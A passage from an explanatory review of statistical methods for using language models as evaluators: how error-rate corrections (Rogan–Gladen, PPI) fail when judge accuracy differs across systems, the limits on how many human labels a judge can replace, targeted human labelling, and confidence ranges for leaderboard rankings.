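Lee and colleagues simulated the situation in the first column, with a true rate of 50% on the test items and 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, because the simulation kept the evaluator's error rates fixed. The second column is more realistic for preferences, because close outputs are harder to judge.

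### Do error rates stay constant?

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether an evaluator's error rates are the same for different coding agents. Thirty-five agents had each tried to fix the same 250 software faults, and the software's own tests had recorded which repairs worked. Three language models judged the repairs without seeing the test results. Li then shuffled the agents' names among repairs of the same fault that had the same test result. Shuffling should make no difference if an evaluator's errors don't depend on the agent, but it did for all three evaluators. A similar test on customer-service agents rejected constant error rates for all four evaluators used there.

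The evaluators accepted more failed repairs from the more capable agents, perhaps because a strong agent's failures look more convincing. A follow-up with eight configurations of another agent showed the same pattern. This error is a problem for a company testing whether its new version is better.

Over 20 pairs of versions, a Rogan–Gladen correction using error rates from the previous version's labels raised the average error in the estimated difference from 3.8 points with raw evaluator scores to 19.5 points. The correction divides any change in the evaluator's behaviour by J, so a few pairs with a very low J may account for much of the increase. In about a quarter of the resampled datasets, Li could not calculate the correction because at least one J was zero or negative.

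Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where a corrected estimate ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the evaluator and one calibration set shared by both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The evaluator's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24.

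Fiedler shows that when models share labels, the only weight that removes the bias from PPI is λ = 1/J, which turns PPI into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Fiedler proposes comparing J between systems before sharing a calibration set, and treats a clear difference as a strong warning. A small difference doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the change in J included zero, yet the shared correction led to the conclusion that two practically equal models differed by 9 points. The correction can fail even when J doesn't change. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% and specificity rises from 80% to 85%, J remains 0.60, but Rogan–Gladen with the old rates estimates B's win rate at 47% when the true rate is 55%.

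Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better, and Fiedler's reporting checklist allows it. But to detect a 5-point drop in sensitivity with 90% power, the company would need about 2,650 new labels and a similar number of old ones, while it could measure the win rate directly with 1,051 new labels.

Li and Fiedler studied evaluators that graded one output at a time. An evaluator that sees both outputs might have steadier error rates, but the Arena data don't support relying on that. Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.46 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each pair of models had fewer than 50 labels, so chance could explain much of this gap. It is safer to draw the calibration set at random from the comparisons of A and B themselves.

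### How many labels an evaluator can save

With unlimited evaluator labels, the tuned method gives the same precision as having 1/(1 − r²) times as many human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better for yes-or-no labels and random sampling. They also proved that if the evaluator agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, r² is at most ½, so the method can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit applies, for example, when a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and an older model grades about 85% of the new model's answers correctly.

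Agreement alone is a poor guide to how many human labels an evaluator saves, because much of it can be due to chance when one system is far ahead. An evaluator that agrees with users only by chance has an r of zero and saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated that using GPT-4 as the evaluator could reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two for all six models on MT-Bench. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the reduction in labels exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Reductions were slightly larger with an evaluator's probabilities than with its picks. In earlier work that they review, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

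The factor-of-two rule rarely applies to a close preference study, though. "Success" in such a study means winning a comparison, and B wins 55% of the time, so the rule doesn't cover any evaluator that agrees with users on more than 55% of requests. AlpacaEval seems to fall outside the rule, since Rogan–Gladen can beat human labels only if the evaluator's r² is above ½.

Disagreement among users sets a tighter limit for the company. The best possible prediction of a single vote is pᵢ, the share of users who prefer B on that request. The highest possible r² is therefore ρ, the intraclass correlation of votes on the same request, and the saving can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). With the company's ρ of 0.20, even an evaluator that predicted every pᵢ perfectly would make 200 labels only as informative as about 250 labels without it. The 80% accuracy used earlier would need a ρ of at least 0.36.

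| Evaluator | Human labels for 90% power at a 55% win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1,051 |
| Best possible on the company's requests | about 845 |
| Right 80% of the time | about 673 |

If ρ were 0.6, as it might be when users largely agree on each request, the best evaluator would reduce the number to about 420.

Arawjo's rule of thumb supports the same conclusion. It says an evaluator is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and is too poor below 0.2. The company could hope for an r² of about 0.2 at best. Arawjo's software does not calculate results from fewer than 15 human labels. With so few, the estimated weight λ is mostly noise, and Arawjo shrinks it to keep the method stable.

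An evaluator can save even fewer labels when it grades each system's outputs separately and the company wants to know the difference between the systems. Two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so there is less real difference to detect, while the evaluator's separate errors on the two outputs add up. If it makes the same error on both outputs, the errors cancel, which offsets some of this loss. In Li's coding data, adding the evaluators to 80 tasks with known results for both versions shortened the interval by only 5%, as much as labelling about nine more tasks would have.

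### Putting human labels where the evaluator is weak

The limit of 1/(1 − r²) assumes that the company samples requests at random and treats the evaluator as equally reliable on all of them. It can do better if it knows where the evaluator goes wrong. Suppose half the requests are factual questions, on which the evaluator is right 95% of the time, and half are creative ones, on which it is right 65% of the time. Users are evenly split on both. The overall accuracy is still 80%, but 200 labels can be worth more than 312:

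| Use of 200 human labels | Worth |
|---|---|
| One correction for all requests | 312 |
| Separate corrections, 100 labels on each kind | 364 |
| Separate corrections, 63 factual and 137 creative | 414 |

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) turns this into a study design. The evaluator rates every item, and people rate a subsample with more of the kinds of items for which the evaluator predicts human ratings poorly. An estimator from the literature on missing data corrects for the unequal sampling. It stays valid even if the model that predicts human ratings is wrong, because the researchers set the sampling probabilities themselves. The estimator's variance formula gives the numbers of human and evaluator ratings needed for a chosen statistical power.

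The gains depend on knowing the evaluator's weak spots beforehand. With a small pilot, a company could easily mistake chance differences between kinds of request for real ones and label the wrong kinds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses prior knowledge to set bounds on the evaluator's error rates, then estimates those rates and the win rate together within the bounds. This helps if the bounds are right. A version of the method lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs.

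### Ranking many models

A leaderboard can use the same correction for all its models at once. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues use many evaluator comparisons and a smaller number of human ones to estimate how often each model would beat a randomly chosen rival. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this method doesn't require placing the models on a single scale. They report a range of possible ranks for each model instead of a single position. If three of 12 models are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, its range is 4 to 7.

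Chatzi and colleagues build one joint confidence region for all the win rates to decide which differences are clear. Two models count as different only if the region contains no point where their win rates are equal. With enough data, all the ranges are simultaneously correct with the chosen probability, however poorly the evaluator matches human judgments.

A test of the method used Arena votes for 12 models, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as evaluators. Each of 1,000 trials used 6,336 comparisons, 96 for every pair of models. Ranges based on an evaluator alone were often inconsistent with human preferences. Adding human votes on some of the comparisons made the ranges much more likely to contain the human ranking.

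With 12 models and a joint 95% confidence region, two win rates must differ by about 4.6 standard errors before the method separates them, compared with about 3.4 under a Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs. The joint region therefore needs nearly twice as much data for the same chance of separating two close models, which can offset most of the data saved by using a good evaluator.
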